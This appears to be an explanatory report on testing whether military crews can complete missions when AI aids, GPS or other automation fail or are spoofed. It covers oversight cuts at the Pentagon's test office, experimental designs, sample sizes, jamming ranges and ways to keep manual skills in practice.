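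Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI is unreliable on 50 out of 1,000 images. The monitor catches 90% of these but raises a false alarm on 10% of the other 950. The operator gets 45 necessary handovers and 95 unnecessary ones, while five bad results go unnoticed. More than two-thirds of the handovers are false alarms, so the operator may stop taking them seriously. Testers who assess the monitor without an operator might count the 90% as a success and miss this problem.

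Such a monitor may also miss careful spoofing. One check the guidebook suggests is whether an input lies outside the range of the AI's training data. A supertanker's position on dry land would fail that check, but a false position half a mile from the true one might pass.

The advice on runtime assurance applies only if designers choose that approach, and even then a programme need not follow the guidebook. The guidebook leaves the testing of generative AI mostly to later editions, and describes it as still in its infancy. It does discuss reinforcement learning, whose uses include automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare. Losing the automation at the wrong moment in these jobs could be very dangerous, yet the binding AI manual excludes reinforcement learning.

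### How aircraft rules grade a fallback

Military aircraft designers have long had more exact rules. The US specification MIL-F-8785C, from 1980, uses three levels to grade how well an aircraft flies and limits how often failures may reduce it to the lower two. The limits in the table apply at the speeds and altitudes that the aircraft's missions require.

| Level | How the aircraft flies | How often failures may cause this |
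|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clearly adequate for the mission | – |
| 2 | Adequate for the mission, but with more work for the pilot or some loss of effectiveness | Fewer than 1 flight in 100 |
| 3 | Safe to control, but with excessive workload or inadequate effectiveness | Fewer than 1 flight in 10,000 |

A fleet that makes 20,000 flights a year could therefore have fewer than 200 flights at Level 2 because of failures, and fewer than two at Level 3. Even at Level 3, the pilot must be able to land.

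For the takeover, the specification also requires that the crew get an immediate and easily understood sign of any failure they must act on. Engineers checking whether an aircraft complies must allow time for a cue to reach the pilot, and then for the pilot to diagnose the problem and respond. The AI manual requires testers to look at whether users react, but gives no such method for judging whether they react soon enough.

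The A-10's manual fallback matches the scale's description of Level 3. Air Force testers found in 1976 that pilots could land in manual reversion, but only with excessive workload. On this scale, the A-10's cables can get the aircraft home but are poorly suited to continuing an attack.

The aircraft rules have limits as models for AI aids. Their probabilities are based on random equipment failures, but an enemy can deliberately jam an aid when a crew needs it most. Test pilots usually rate how an aircraft flies, and their ratings cannot show how an ordinary pilot would do after two years without practice. The standard that replaced the specification also leaves many of the numbers for each programme to set.

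Image analysis and planning have no agreed scale like the one for flying qualities. But a programme could write a requirement in the same form, for example that analysts who lose their AI aid must still check at least half as many images an hour without missing more targets. Testers could then decide whether the analysts had passed.

### Who enforces the rules

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over weapons that reached troops with serious faults. The office approves operational test plans, and any exceptions to the test manuals, for programmes on its oversight list. For other programmes, the military services and their test agencies mostly apply the rules themselves.

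On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop any functions that duplicated others' work or that the law did not require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The table shows GAO's count of authorised civilian positions. The totals are sums of GAO's rows.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
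|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had half its earlier positions. The cyber team was nearly back to full size, but the land warfare team had about a quarter of its earlier positions and the air warfare team had fewer than half.

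Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the starting figure as 126 positions, as does a lawmakers' letter citing the slides in GAO's report. The reason this differs from the table is unclear, but the first round of cuts removed about two-thirds of the positions by one count and three-quarters by the other.

The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. The fall had causes other than the staff cuts. According to Military Times, some programmes had finished testing, the department had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided that some no longer needed oversight.

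The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, or programmes in areas they did not know well. Military Times reports that they identified electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing, as one of the gaps. This could affect tests of fallbacks, because an official who does not know what a modern jammer can do may approve a test with one that is far too weak to make the crew use its fallback.

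The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and staff had less secure workspace for classified material. GAO reported that some of the office's processes became simpler, but warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. It did not identify a weapon in which this had happened.

Many new systems are not on the oversight list. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of about 110 efforts under the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster way to buy equipment with fewer of the usual steps. Staff were worried that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. DOT&E says it may keep AI programmes under oversight until it has a proven way of testing their updates, but this helps only with programmes already on the list.

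Hegseth's memo estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year and argued that they would make forces more lethal, ready and efficient. In November 2025, he gave a broader reason for accepting less certainty about new equipment: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Long tests can also lead to deaths, because troops are in danger while they wait for better weapons.

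This is a serious argument for fielding a useful system before it is perfect, but a much weaker one for skipping tests of the fallback. The faster an aid reaches its users, the more likely they are to encounter undiscovered faults, and the more they need to be able to work without it.

In August 2026, lawmakers wrote to Hegseth objecting that, as of May, the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the cuts. They oppose the reorganisation, but their letter quotes GAO's findings closely (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). It also reports that the Pentagon had carried out none of the 13 recommendations on test policy that GAO made in December 2025. The Pentagon had agreed fully with seven of them and partly with five. The recommendations included involving testers earlier and getting continuing feedback from users, which could help designers find a weak fallback while it is still cheap to fix.

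### What the test office reports

The office's annual reports have been one of the main public sources on how military equipment performs when something goes wrong. The latest, for fiscal 2025, includes the findings about delays to the new military GPS signal and faults in the Navy's receivers. Those findings show that a technical fallback is late, but finding out how well a crew navigates after losing GPS would require testing the crew.

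The report's introduction describes surveys as "often the only means" of evaluating usability, workload, fatigue and frustration. This is worrying because, although surveys are a reasonable way to find out how frustrated an operator feels, they are a poor way to learn whether the operator could do the job unaided. The pilots in Hollister's study had no accurate sense of their own skill. Testers can measure unaided performance directly by switching off the aid and scoring the work.

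DOT&E also wants to greatly reduce or even end the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. This could help if it brings ordinary crews in earlier, but it could do harm if results from engineers and expert test pilots replace trials with typical users. These experts know the system thoroughly and may know which failure is coming.

The public may find it harder to check which of these happens. According to the Office of Senator Warren, all of the test office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website by July 31, 2026. The lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore them and to explain the analysis behind their removal.

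## How to test a crew with its automation degraded

None of the American test rules clearly requires a crew to finish its mission with an AI aid switched off. A programme that wants to know whether its crews could do so must design its own test, without a standard set of measures. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the department's measures of how people work with autonomous machines as "not yet comprehensive or mature". However, the programme can take most parts of the test from published experiments.

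### An invented aid and four conditions

Suppose an army has a tool that labels each vehicle in a reconnaissance drone's video as a missile launcher, another military vehicle or a civilian one. A crew of two flies the drone along a road for 30 minutes, ahead of a convoy. Each half of the route has three launchers hidden among dozens of other vehicles. Before the flight, the testers decide that the crew succeeds if, in the second half, it reports all three launchers in time for the convoy to stop and does not report any civilian vehicle as a launcher.

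Every crew flies the same route in a simulator, under one of four conditions:

- The tool works throughout.
- The tool shuts down halfway, and an alarm tells the crew that it has gone.
- The tool keeps running, but from halfway it labels launchers as civilian lorries.
- The crew has never had the tool and has always searched by eye.

The table gives invented results.

| Condition | Crews that succeed |
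|---|---|
| Aid working | 95% |
| Aid announced as lost | 70% |
| Aid silently wrong | 45% |
| Always manual | 85% |

The gap of 25 percentage points between crews with a working aid and crews that lost it measures how much crews depend on the aid. It does not show that the aid has harmed anyone, because losing a very good aid leaves a large gap even if nobody's skills have faded. Comparison with the always-manual crews divides the gap into two parts. These crews score 10 points below crews with a working aid, so the aid adds 10 points for people who have kept their skills. They score 15 points above crews that lost the aid, and this difference is the performance lost through relying on it.

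Those 15 points still mix two problems. A crew that let the tool do the searching may have lost skill, and it may also have a poor picture of the road when the tool stops. Testers can separate the two by telling some crews before take-off that the tool is unavailable. These crews start with the same picture as the always-manual crews, so any remaining gap is probably a difference in skill.

Comparing how a crew performs with a silently wrong tool and with no tool shows how much worse it is to be misled than to have no help. It also helps a commander decide when to switch off a suspect tool. If p is the chance that the tool is wrong, a crew that keeps using it succeeds 95 − 50p percent of the time, which falls below the 70% success rate without the tool once p exceeds one half. The true threshold would be somewhat higher, because a suspicious crew checks more carefully and should do better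 than 45% when the tool is wrong.

Always-manual crews are the hardest to find. Units that still lack the tool may be reservists or have older equipment, so they would differ from the other units in many ways. The army can avoid these differences by choosing at random which units receive the tool first and testing all of them a year later. New equipment usually arrives in batches anyway, but this comparison is no longer possible once every unit has the tool.

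### A laboratory version

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran an experiment close to this design. They trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When an alarm sounded, the students had to find the fault and order the right repair. Fourteen students always worked by hand. The other 42 worked by hand for 40 minutes, then with one of three versions of an aid for two hours, then by hand again. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis just before they lost it.

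While the aid was right, students who had it diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly, compared with 91% for the manual group. When it was wrong, 18 of the 42 students who had it followed it, while 13 of the 14 manual students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Without the manual group, a reader could have attributed those 18 errors to an unusually difficult fault.

After the aid was gone, the students diagnosed faults faster than they had at the start and about as accurately. Those whose aid had also carried out the repair steps got slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level within limits, while the others improved. This is weak evidence about long-term skill loss, because the students had learned the task only the day before.

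### Time since the last manual practice

Crews fresh from training will also make a manual fallback look better than it would be in the field. A unit that tries out new equipment has often just finished a course on it, whereas a unit in the field may not have searched by eye for months.

The testers should therefore vary the time since crews last practised by hand. They could choose half of the aided crews at random to practise by hand a week before the test, and leave the other half without practice for six months. If the tool then shuts down and 85% of the recently practised crews succeed but only 55% of the others, the average is the 70% in the table, which describes neither group. The comparison would also show how much skill a short refresher could restore. An army that can test only one interval should choose the longest that its crews normally go without practice.

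### Why each crew can be surprised only once

A crew that knows the tool will fail today will reread the checklist, watch the labels closely and perhaps search by eye from the start. The test then measures how well the crew does the manual work, but gives almost no evidence of whether the crew would notice a failure on an ordinary day.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) measured how much one earlier failure changes people's behaviour. In the study, 88 students did the same life-support task with an aid. The aid made a mistake at the end of the session for everyone, and for half of the students it also made one at the beginning. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier mistake followed the wrong advice at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one.

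In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen the early mistake went on checking 97% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the other students. The experiment was too short to show whether people relax again after a few months. Until someone tests that, testers can get only one clean result from each crew for an unexpected failure, because the crew will be suspicious in later runs.

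Testers also have to keep crews from anticipating that one surprise. Reichenbach and colleagues told all the students to expect five blocks of work, though nobody did more than four, so that the students could not guess when the session would end. A military test team could fly some missions without a fault, and test crews from the same base within a few days of each other, before word gets round. The team need not lie about the tool. In both laboratory experiments, the researchers warned students that the aid was imperfect and told them always to check it, yet many still followed its bad advice.

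A sudden alarm can affect a crew separately from the loss of the tool. Chen (2026) had 26 pilots each fly eight simulated scenarios designed to startle or surprise them to different degrees. Pilots who reported being more startled processed information more slowly, but the study found no significant link between surprise and processing speed. By the eighth scenario the pilots presumably expected something to happen, which may have weakened any effect of surprise. This is a reason to test the drone crew with the real alarm at its real volume when the tool shuts down.

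### What to measure

A single pass mark would hide where crews go wrong, so the test needs several measures.

| Measure | How to score it for the drone crew |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the shutdown or first wrong label until someone says or does something that shows doubt |
| Time to take over | From that moment until the crew is searching the video by eye |
| Task accuracy | Launchers found and civilian vehicles wrongly reported, counted separately |
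| Mission completed | All three launchers reported in time, with no civilian vehicle reported |
| Tasks dropped | Radio checks and fuel entries missed, compared with the first half of the flight |

The average time crews take to notice a fault can mislead. If six crews out of ten notice after an average of 40 seconds and four never notice, the average describes only the six that did. It is better to report the share of crews that had noticed after 30 seconds, one minute and five minutes.

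Testers also cannot assume that a crew has noticed something just because it looked in the right place. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the 2012 experiment, 11 had opened every reading that contradicted it. Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student made the decision and asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 students in their study who followed the wrong advice, five had checked everything they needed to, but four of those five did not seem to have properly taken it in, even though they would have looked careful in eye-tracking and click logs.

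Some runs must have no fault, because a crew that distrusts every label will report one every time. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* reanalyses a 2026 experiment by Tan and colleagues in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each person completed 12 scenarios. The aid's reliability fell by 5 or 10% in some scenarios, and those in which it did not fall let researchers count false reports of failure.

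The best model for testing mission completion is an experiment by Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), reported in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*. Thirty teams flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Each team had two participants and a pilot they believed was an AI, but who was really a researcher in another room. In the last mission, the pilot acted as if an attacker had hijacked the drone, flying it towards an enemy position while sending messages that it was on course. To pass, a team had to report the diversion, get the drone back on course and take a good photograph within ten minutes, so a team that noticed the hijack but didn't get the photograph failed.

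How a crew recovers matters as well as whether it does. SERC, a systems engineering research centre funded by the Pentagon, recruited pilots at the Air Force Institute of Technology for an experiment on simulated cyberattacks against drones. The pilots chose between faster recovery options and slower, better ones, and the researchers examined what they did to confirm the problem. A drone crew could diagnose the bad labels correctly and still fail the convoy by restarting the software when it had time only to search by eye.

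Crews often cope with degraded automation by neglecting other tasks. In the life-support experiments, students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so the researchers could see whether they did well on the main task by neglecting these two. People absorbed in one failure can be slow to notice the next, so it would be useful to add a minor fuel warning late in the drone mission.

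### How many crews the test needs

Suppose the army wants to find out whether crews that lost the tool do worse than crews that have always worked by hand. If the true success rates are 70% and 90%, the number of crews needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average, 0.80. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% (two-sided), and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call its power. With these numbers,

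n = [1.96 × √0.32 + 0.84 × √0.30]² / 0.20² = 2.46 / 0.04 ≈ 62

Four conditions would therefore take 248 crews. Splitting the three aided conditions by time since practice makes seven groups, which would take 434 crews. Detecting smaller differences takes many more crews per group, about 199 to tell 90% from 80%.

A programme might ask only whether the fallback is good enough, for example whether crews succeed at least 90% of the time. If their success rate were exactly 90%, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be 0.90^29, or 4.7%. The test therefore needs at least 29 successes in a row to show a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. If one crew fails, the test needs 46 crews in total, and if two fail it needs 61.

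This standard would often reject a fallback that deserved to pass. If the true success rate were 95%, all 29 crews would succeed only 23% of the time (0.95^29). A service could reduce this risk by planning from the start for a larger test that allowed a few failures.

Military tests rarely come near these numbers. FlightGlobal reports that the AARGM-ER, a missile that attacks air defence radars, had three tests against simulated air defences in fiscal 2025 and succeeded in one. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 91%. Studies of people are larger but still small: Gray had 12 pilots, Holt and colleagues had complete data from 18 teams, and Vogl and colleagues had 24 aviators.

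If all ten crews in one group succeed, at least five of the ten in the other group must fail before the difference is statistically significant. Ten successes out of ten show only that the true success rate is probably above 74%. Tests this small can reveal a fallback that fails very often, but they will usually miss one that fails three times in ten.

Timing how long each crew takes to notice the degradation gives more information than recording a pass or a fail. If the average times of two groups differ by one standard deviation, about 17 crews per group are enough to detect the difference. But crews that notice sooner may not complete more missions, so testers still need to measure the success rate.

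### Repeated runs, pooling and simulators

Testing the same crews several times is the obvious way to get more from them. But a good crew tends to do well every time, so its fifth run adds less information than a first run by a new crew. If N crews each fly m missions, the effective number of independent missions is roughly

N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r measures how alike the results of one crew are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different crews) to 1 (identical). Twenty crews that fly five missions each provide 100 results, but if r is 0.4 these are worth only about 38 independent ones. However many missions they fly, the total can never exceed 50.

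Repeated runs help more when each crew is compared with itself. Suppose that 25% of crews succeed only with the tool, 5% succeed only without it, and the rest do equally well or badly either way. A test could then detect the drop in success from 90% to 70% with about 57 crews flying both ways, instead of 124 crews flying once each. This design suits the comparison between a working tool and an announced loss. It cannot compare crews that lost the tool with crews that have always worked manually, since no crew can be in both groups. It also cannot repeat a crew's first unexpected loss of the tool, since later losses will be less of a surprise.

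The order of failures also matters. Johnson and colleagues calculated that 27 teams would be enough to detect a medium-sized difference between three kinds of training, because each team flew five missions. But every team met the failures in the same order, with more complex ones later. Teams overcame fewer equipment failures in the later missions, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of difficulty from the effects of tiredness or practice. Rotating the order between teams would have helped separate them.

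The same experiment is a reason not to trust one's expectations about training. The researchers predicted that practice in passing on information promptly would help teams with equipment failures, and that warnings about the AI's limits would help with failures of the AI. Neither effect clearly appeared, but the practice in passing on information did help with the AI's failures. The experiment had only ten teams in each group, so the result needs repeating before an army bases a course on it.

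DOT&E wants testers to combine data from separate events. That works if the events used the same fault, the same measures and the same version of the software. Otherwise the pooled result can be misleading. Suppose 20 out of 20 crews succeed under weak jamming and 5 out of 9 succeed under strong jamming. The pooled success rate is 25 out of 29, or 86%, even though nearly half of the crews failed under strong jamming, the condition closest to war. A statistical model that allows each event its own success rate can use data from the other events to improve each estimate somewhat, but it can't make up for a lack of trials under strong jamming.

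Simulators make each run inexpensive and allow testers to repeat the same fault exactly, but they don't increase the number of crews available to test. Their results can also be precise but misleading if the simulation is unrealistic. For example, if the simulated jammer is much weaker than the enemy's, a thousand runs will only make testers more confident in the wrong number.

Suppose the army can spare 60 crews for the drone test. It could keep 20 always-manual crews and give the tool to the other 40, which would not practise by hand for six months before the test. Every crew would fly two missions. The tool would work on the first mission. On the second, 20 of the crews using it would lose it and the other 20 would get wrong labels. If the invented success rates were true, the test would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the 15-point loss from reliance, but nearly an 80% chance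 of detecting the 40-point gap between crews with wrong labels and always-manual crews. The army should therefore decide in advance not to treat a statistically insignificant result on the loss from reliance as evidence that there is no loss.

### Jamming on a real range

Jamming is the most realistic way to take away an aid that needs a data link or satellite positioning, but it can also disrupt other people who use the same signals. FFI's *Jamming*, an article from Norway's defence research institute, points out that banks, power suppliers, communication networks and transport all depend on satellite signals for timing or positioning. Jamming can reach further at height, since a jammer on the ground has a clear line of sight to an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 400 kilometres away.

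Testers therefore need permission and a remote site. Norway holds the annual Jammertest on the island of Andøya. The Norwegian Communications Authority's *Jammertest 2022* (2023) describes a five-day event in September 2022 where companies, researchers, defence organisations and public bodies could expose their equipment to jamming and spoofing under controlled conditions. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) calls Jammertest the largest open-air campaign of its kind. ESA's engineers took a mobile laboratory there in September 2025 to compare how different systems respond. The event mainly tests equipment, and testers would need to bring many more crews to learn how people respond.

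DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its fiscal 2025 report, says that safety, security, cost and logistics limit live testing on American ranges. It calls for more, and more varied, GPS and data-link jammers to represent a modern enemy.

False signals are especially dangerous in flight. In ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*, the air ambulance pilot Lars Amdal says that when the displayed position shifts, "we cannot know if it is really us moving or the signal". A sensible test team would fly in clear weather, well above the ground, with a safety pilot who has a trustworthy display. But clear weather lets the crew check its position by looking outside, and a safety pilot who suddenly becomes attentive can give the fault away. The testers also need a rule, written beforehand, for scoring runs in which the safety pilot has to step in.

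### Injecting faults without transmitting

Fault injection means deliberately putting an error into a system to see what happens. Testers can do it at several points between the satellite signal and the crew's display. Halldale Group's *Train Against GNSS Jamming Without Transmitting Anything* describes PARALLAX, a device that the company Force Effect launched in November 2026. It sits between a vehicle's satellite antenna and its receiver and mixes false signals or noise with the real ones, without transmitting anything over the air. Planners place imaginary jammers on a map, and the device calculates how strongly each would affect the receiver, allowing for terrain. The article is a product announcement and gives no test results, but the approach would avoid most of the problems with getting permission to jam.

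Injecting a fault into one receiver does not remove the danger of a false position in flight, and it can make the failure simpler than a real one. Real interference can also disrupt clocks, radar and AIS. If testers leave everything else working, the crew has a reliable cross-check, like the 747 pilots' correct altimeters, that it might not have in war.

For the drone crew's target-recognition tool, the simplest method is to replace the software's labels with a scripted list. The difficulty is choosing believable errors. If the testers label a launcher in plain view as a lorry, almost anyone will notice, but if they mislabel a heavily camouflaged one, the always-manual crews will miss it too. The testers should start with mistakes the tool has actually made, and use the always-manual crews to find out how hard each one is to catch. Where the aid talks to its users, a hidden person can play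 its part, as in Johnson's experiment, and make errors at planned moments.

DOT&E supports feeding simulated threats into real equipment on a range, which is a middle option between a full simulator and live jamming. The crew handles real controls in a moving vehicle while software simulates the enemy. The reliability of the result depends on how well the enemy is modelled, and good models are scarce. DOT&E reports that recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated.

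The best way to check a substitute for live testing, such as a simulator, is to run the same fault live with a few crews and compare how long crews take to notice it in each setting. A test with ten crews on a range could show that people take two minutes to notice a fault they catch in 15 seconds in the simulator. Ten crews would be too few to detect a difference of a few seconds, which could still matter to a crew under missile attack.

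## Keeping manual skills in practice or giving them up

If a test shows that crews do badly without an aid, the force has four options. It can make every crew practise the manual skill, keep only a few specialists in practice, add a second machine that does not depend on the first, or accept the loss and plan for crews to abandon the task when the aid fails. A force can also accept the loss without planning to, if a lesson is cut from a course and nobody decides what crews should do instead.

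### Ways of practising

The simplest approach is a refresher at fixed intervals. Suppose 90% of soldiers can do a drill one week after training, and the share then follows the power law of forgetting with an exponent of 0.2. It falls to 70% after (0.90/0.70)^(1/0.2), or about 3.5 weeks, so a unit that wants to stay at or above 70% needs its first refresher by then. Later gaps can be longer, because people forget more slowly after spaced practice.

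Some skills need very frequent practice. On US aircraft carriers, landing signal officers guide pilots down and grade every landing. Panella, Roberts and Utterberg (2021), in *Skill Acquisition and Decay in Aircraft Carrier Landings*, analysed 570,698 landing records from 1,713 pilots, mostly from 2004 to 2015. F/A-18 pilots' grades fell with time away, and most of the fall came between 10 and 50 days after their last landing. Only those away for 20 days or less were back to their usual standard by their tenth landing after returning.

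The researchers suspect that flaws in the data explain the incomplete recovery. The database also lacked most of the practice landings that qualified pilots made at airfields, so some pilots who seemed out of practice were not. Pilots who stop practicing completely may therefore lose more skill than the records show.

On a fixed schedule, crews that have kept a skill get as much refresher training as crews that have lost it. Retesting crews first can avoid this. Suppose 100 crews are due an eight-hour refresher, which would take 800 hours in total. If all of them take a one-hour test and only the 30 that fail take the refresher, the total is 100 + 240 = 340 hours. A unit can also test a crew early when its everyday results slip, but this works only if those results reflect manual work.

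Units can also practise by switching the aid off during ordinary work. Volz's flight-planning experiment comes closest to testing this. Students who alternated between the manual tool and the tablet lost less skill than those who relied on the tablet. The crew has to switch off the part of the automation that does the task they need to practise. Most of Casner's 747 pilots still practised hand-flying, but they kept the flight director on, so they got no practice at navigating by radio beacon.

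Instructors can prepare a crew for an aid that is wrong without warning by planting errors in its advice during training. Students in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues were less likely to follow bad advice once they had seen the aid make a mistake.

Active monitoring means doing part of the task mentally while the aid performs it. A navigator can estimate the next position before looking at the display, or a radar operator can classify a track before the software's label appears. This needs no extra equipment or flying time. The evidence for it is indirect. People who tried a puzzle for longer before asking an AI for help improved more, and pilots whose minds wandered made more navigation errors. Neither study assigned people to monitor actively for months and then tested them unaided. Crews may also stop making their own estimates when they are busy.

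### What regulators tell airlines

Airlines have faced this choice for longer than most military users of AI. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, issued a safety alert, SAFO 13002. According to an FAA handout, the alert encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights.

Four years later, the FAA issued a fuller alert, SAFO 17007, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). It recommended that airlines let pilots fly by hand when conditions permit, at least periodically for the whole departure and arrival. The agency said pilots should be free to use any approved combination of automation, including none, and the captain should decide case by case, considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience.

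The FAA said manual flying involved anticipation and managing the aircraft's energy as well as moving the controls, and it cited the 747 experiment. It had also recently added several manual exercises to the training that airlines must provide, including flying without a reliable airspeed reading, which nearly all the pilots in that experiment had handled badly.

The FAA advised against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. That was reasonable, since no study had established how many hours were enough. But without a quota, pilots who doubt their manual flying skills can keep avoiding it, and they probably need the practice most.

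The FAA's later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), covers manual flying together with monitoring and the use of automation. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that European regulators updated their own bulletin in June 2025 and recommend that pilots assess the risk before flying manually.

There is little evidence that any of this advice changed what pilots do. The FAA (2021) gave notice of a survey of how US carriers had responded to SAFO 17007, but it does not appear to have published the results. In the survey that Halldale describes, 30% of 23 airlines admitted that they had limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency, even though the respondents were training managers and chief pilots.

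Airlines could use the flight data they already record to count the minutes pilots flew without the autopilot before and after a change of policy, then give a sample of pilots a surprise test in the simulator. Armed forces could do the same, and can also order practice that an airline would leave to the captain.

### A second machine

A machine does not lose a skill through disuse, although its maps and calibration can go out of date. The main candidates for a machine backup to GPS are inertial, magnetic and automated star navigation.

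An inertial system keeps working under jamming, but it needs something to correct its growing error.

Magnetic navigation can provide that correction. Rocks in the Earth's crust make the magnetic field slightly stronger in some places than in others. A sensor records these changes as the vehicle moves, and a computer searches a magnetic map for the stretch that matches them. The method works at night and in cloud, but it needs a good map, and the computer has to subtract the magnetism of the vehicle's own engine and wiring.

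Automated star navigation does the job of a sextant. A camera or small telescope measures the directions of several stars, and a computer compares these with a star catalogue to correct the position from the inertial navigation system. High-flying aircraft can use it day and night. Ships and low-flying aircraft need gaps in the cloud.

Companies tested magnetic navigation in flight in 2026. Elezhar (2026), in *‘MagNav’ Sharpens Aircraft Navigation by 89% During Four-Hour GPS-Free Flight*, reports the improvement as a percentage, which is hard to interpret without the size of the original error. If the comparison was with an inertial system that drifted one mile an hour, the error after four hours would have fallen from 4 miles to about 0.4, which is less than the error of a good star fix with a sextant.

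That summer, the defence company Northrop Grumman and the technology company SandboxAQ flew a magnetic navigation system on the Lumberjack, a drone cheap enough to lose in an attack. They paired it with a visual navigation system, according to *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations* (D'Urso, 2026), and called the flight a success. The flight shows that the equipment fits on a small aircraft and works in the air, but a commander would also want to know how large its errors were and how well it works where the magnetic map is poor.

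The case for a backup machine is strong when the alternative is a crew that has not practised for a year. Suppose the main aid fails on 10% of missions, and a rusty crew manages without it half the time. The crew then fails on 5% of missions. If a backup also fails 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both machines fail on only 1% of missions (0.10 × 0.10).

But the two machines often fail for related reasons. They may share a power supply, a processor or a faulty software update, or an enemy may attack both. If a shared cause disables both on 2% of missions, and each still fails on 10% overall, both fail on about 2.7% of missions. That is nearly three times the rate for independent machines, but still better than relying on the rusty crew. The crew would do as well as the backup machine only if the shared cause accounted for almost half of the main aid's failures.

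A force should choose a backup that an enemy can't defeat with the same weapon it uses against the main system. Jamming GPS has no effect on a magnetic sensor, and an enemy would struggle to deceive that sensor from far away, because a magnet's field falls with the cube of distance. At ten times the distance, it is a thousand times weaker. An inertial system that takes its corrections from GPS is a much poorer choice, since a spoofer can mislead both.

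People can share a failure too. If a service stops teaching a skill, all its new crews lack it at once.

Machines also do less well at tasks that call for judgement. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, examined flight tests of a helicopter that chose its own landing site. The helicopter could land under controlled conditions but failed in situations its designers had not anticipated. Calculating a position is a much better-defined task than picking a safe field, so it is a better candidate for backup by a second machine.

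### Landing on an aircraft carrier

The US Navy has automated much of one of its most prized manual skills, landing a jet on a carrier. Landing an F/A-18 by hand can take as many as 300 small corrections in the final seconds, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Implementing Precision Landing Mode*. Precision Landing Mode, software that the Navy introduced in 2016, reduces this number by about a factor of ten. The pilot still steers, but the software holds the nose steady and adjusts the flaps to keep the jet on its descent path. The article reports that the share of successful landing attempts rose from 92% to 98%.

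The early version did not work after some faults, so pilots still needed the manual method. An upgrade that reached the fleet in late 2020 can handle failures such as the loss of an engine. *Navy's latest flight control technology sustains safety in the skies* (2021), published by NAVAIR, the command that buys naval aircraft, says the software cut training requirements by up to 50%. Panella and colleagues write that the upgrade made the system fully redundant and removed any need for F/A-18 pilots to train in the old manual modes.

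The Navy has also moved pilots' first carrier landings to later in training. Future fighter pilots used to qualify on a carrier in the T-45, a training jet without the software, before they earned their wings. *Navy ends carrier landings as a requirement to earn ‘Wings of Gold’* (White, 2025) reports that the last students under that requirement qualified in March 2025. Students now qualify after graduation, in the squadrons that teach them to fly their assigned fighter. A Navy official quoted in TWZ's *Carrier Qualifications Axed From Graduation Requirements For New Navy Fighter Pilots (Updated)* said that better technology had made the change possible and that the fleet needed pilots sooner. Students still had to make practice carrier landings at an airfield.

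That was still the position in mid-2026. *Carrier Qualifications Still Happening For A Few Navy Fighter Pilots In Training* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that 26 students qualified on the carrier Eisenhower that June. Only two were future fighter pilots, who took part because there was room. Seven were foreign students, and 17 were going to fly the E-2, a propeller-driven radar aircraft without the landing software. The Navy has begun adding landing automation to the E-2. The jet that replaces the T-45 will not have to touch down in practice carrier landings, though the Navy wants its simulators to cover them.

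In Sandboxx's *The Navy’s plan for its next trainer jet shows how carrier aviation*, Navy pilot Trevor Phillips-Levine describes a trial from 2022 to 2024 in which some students skipped the early qualification. They did worse at the procedures around the ship but not at the landing itself, which supports the later start. The trial does not show how well they would land with the software off, because fighter pilots were by then learning with it on.

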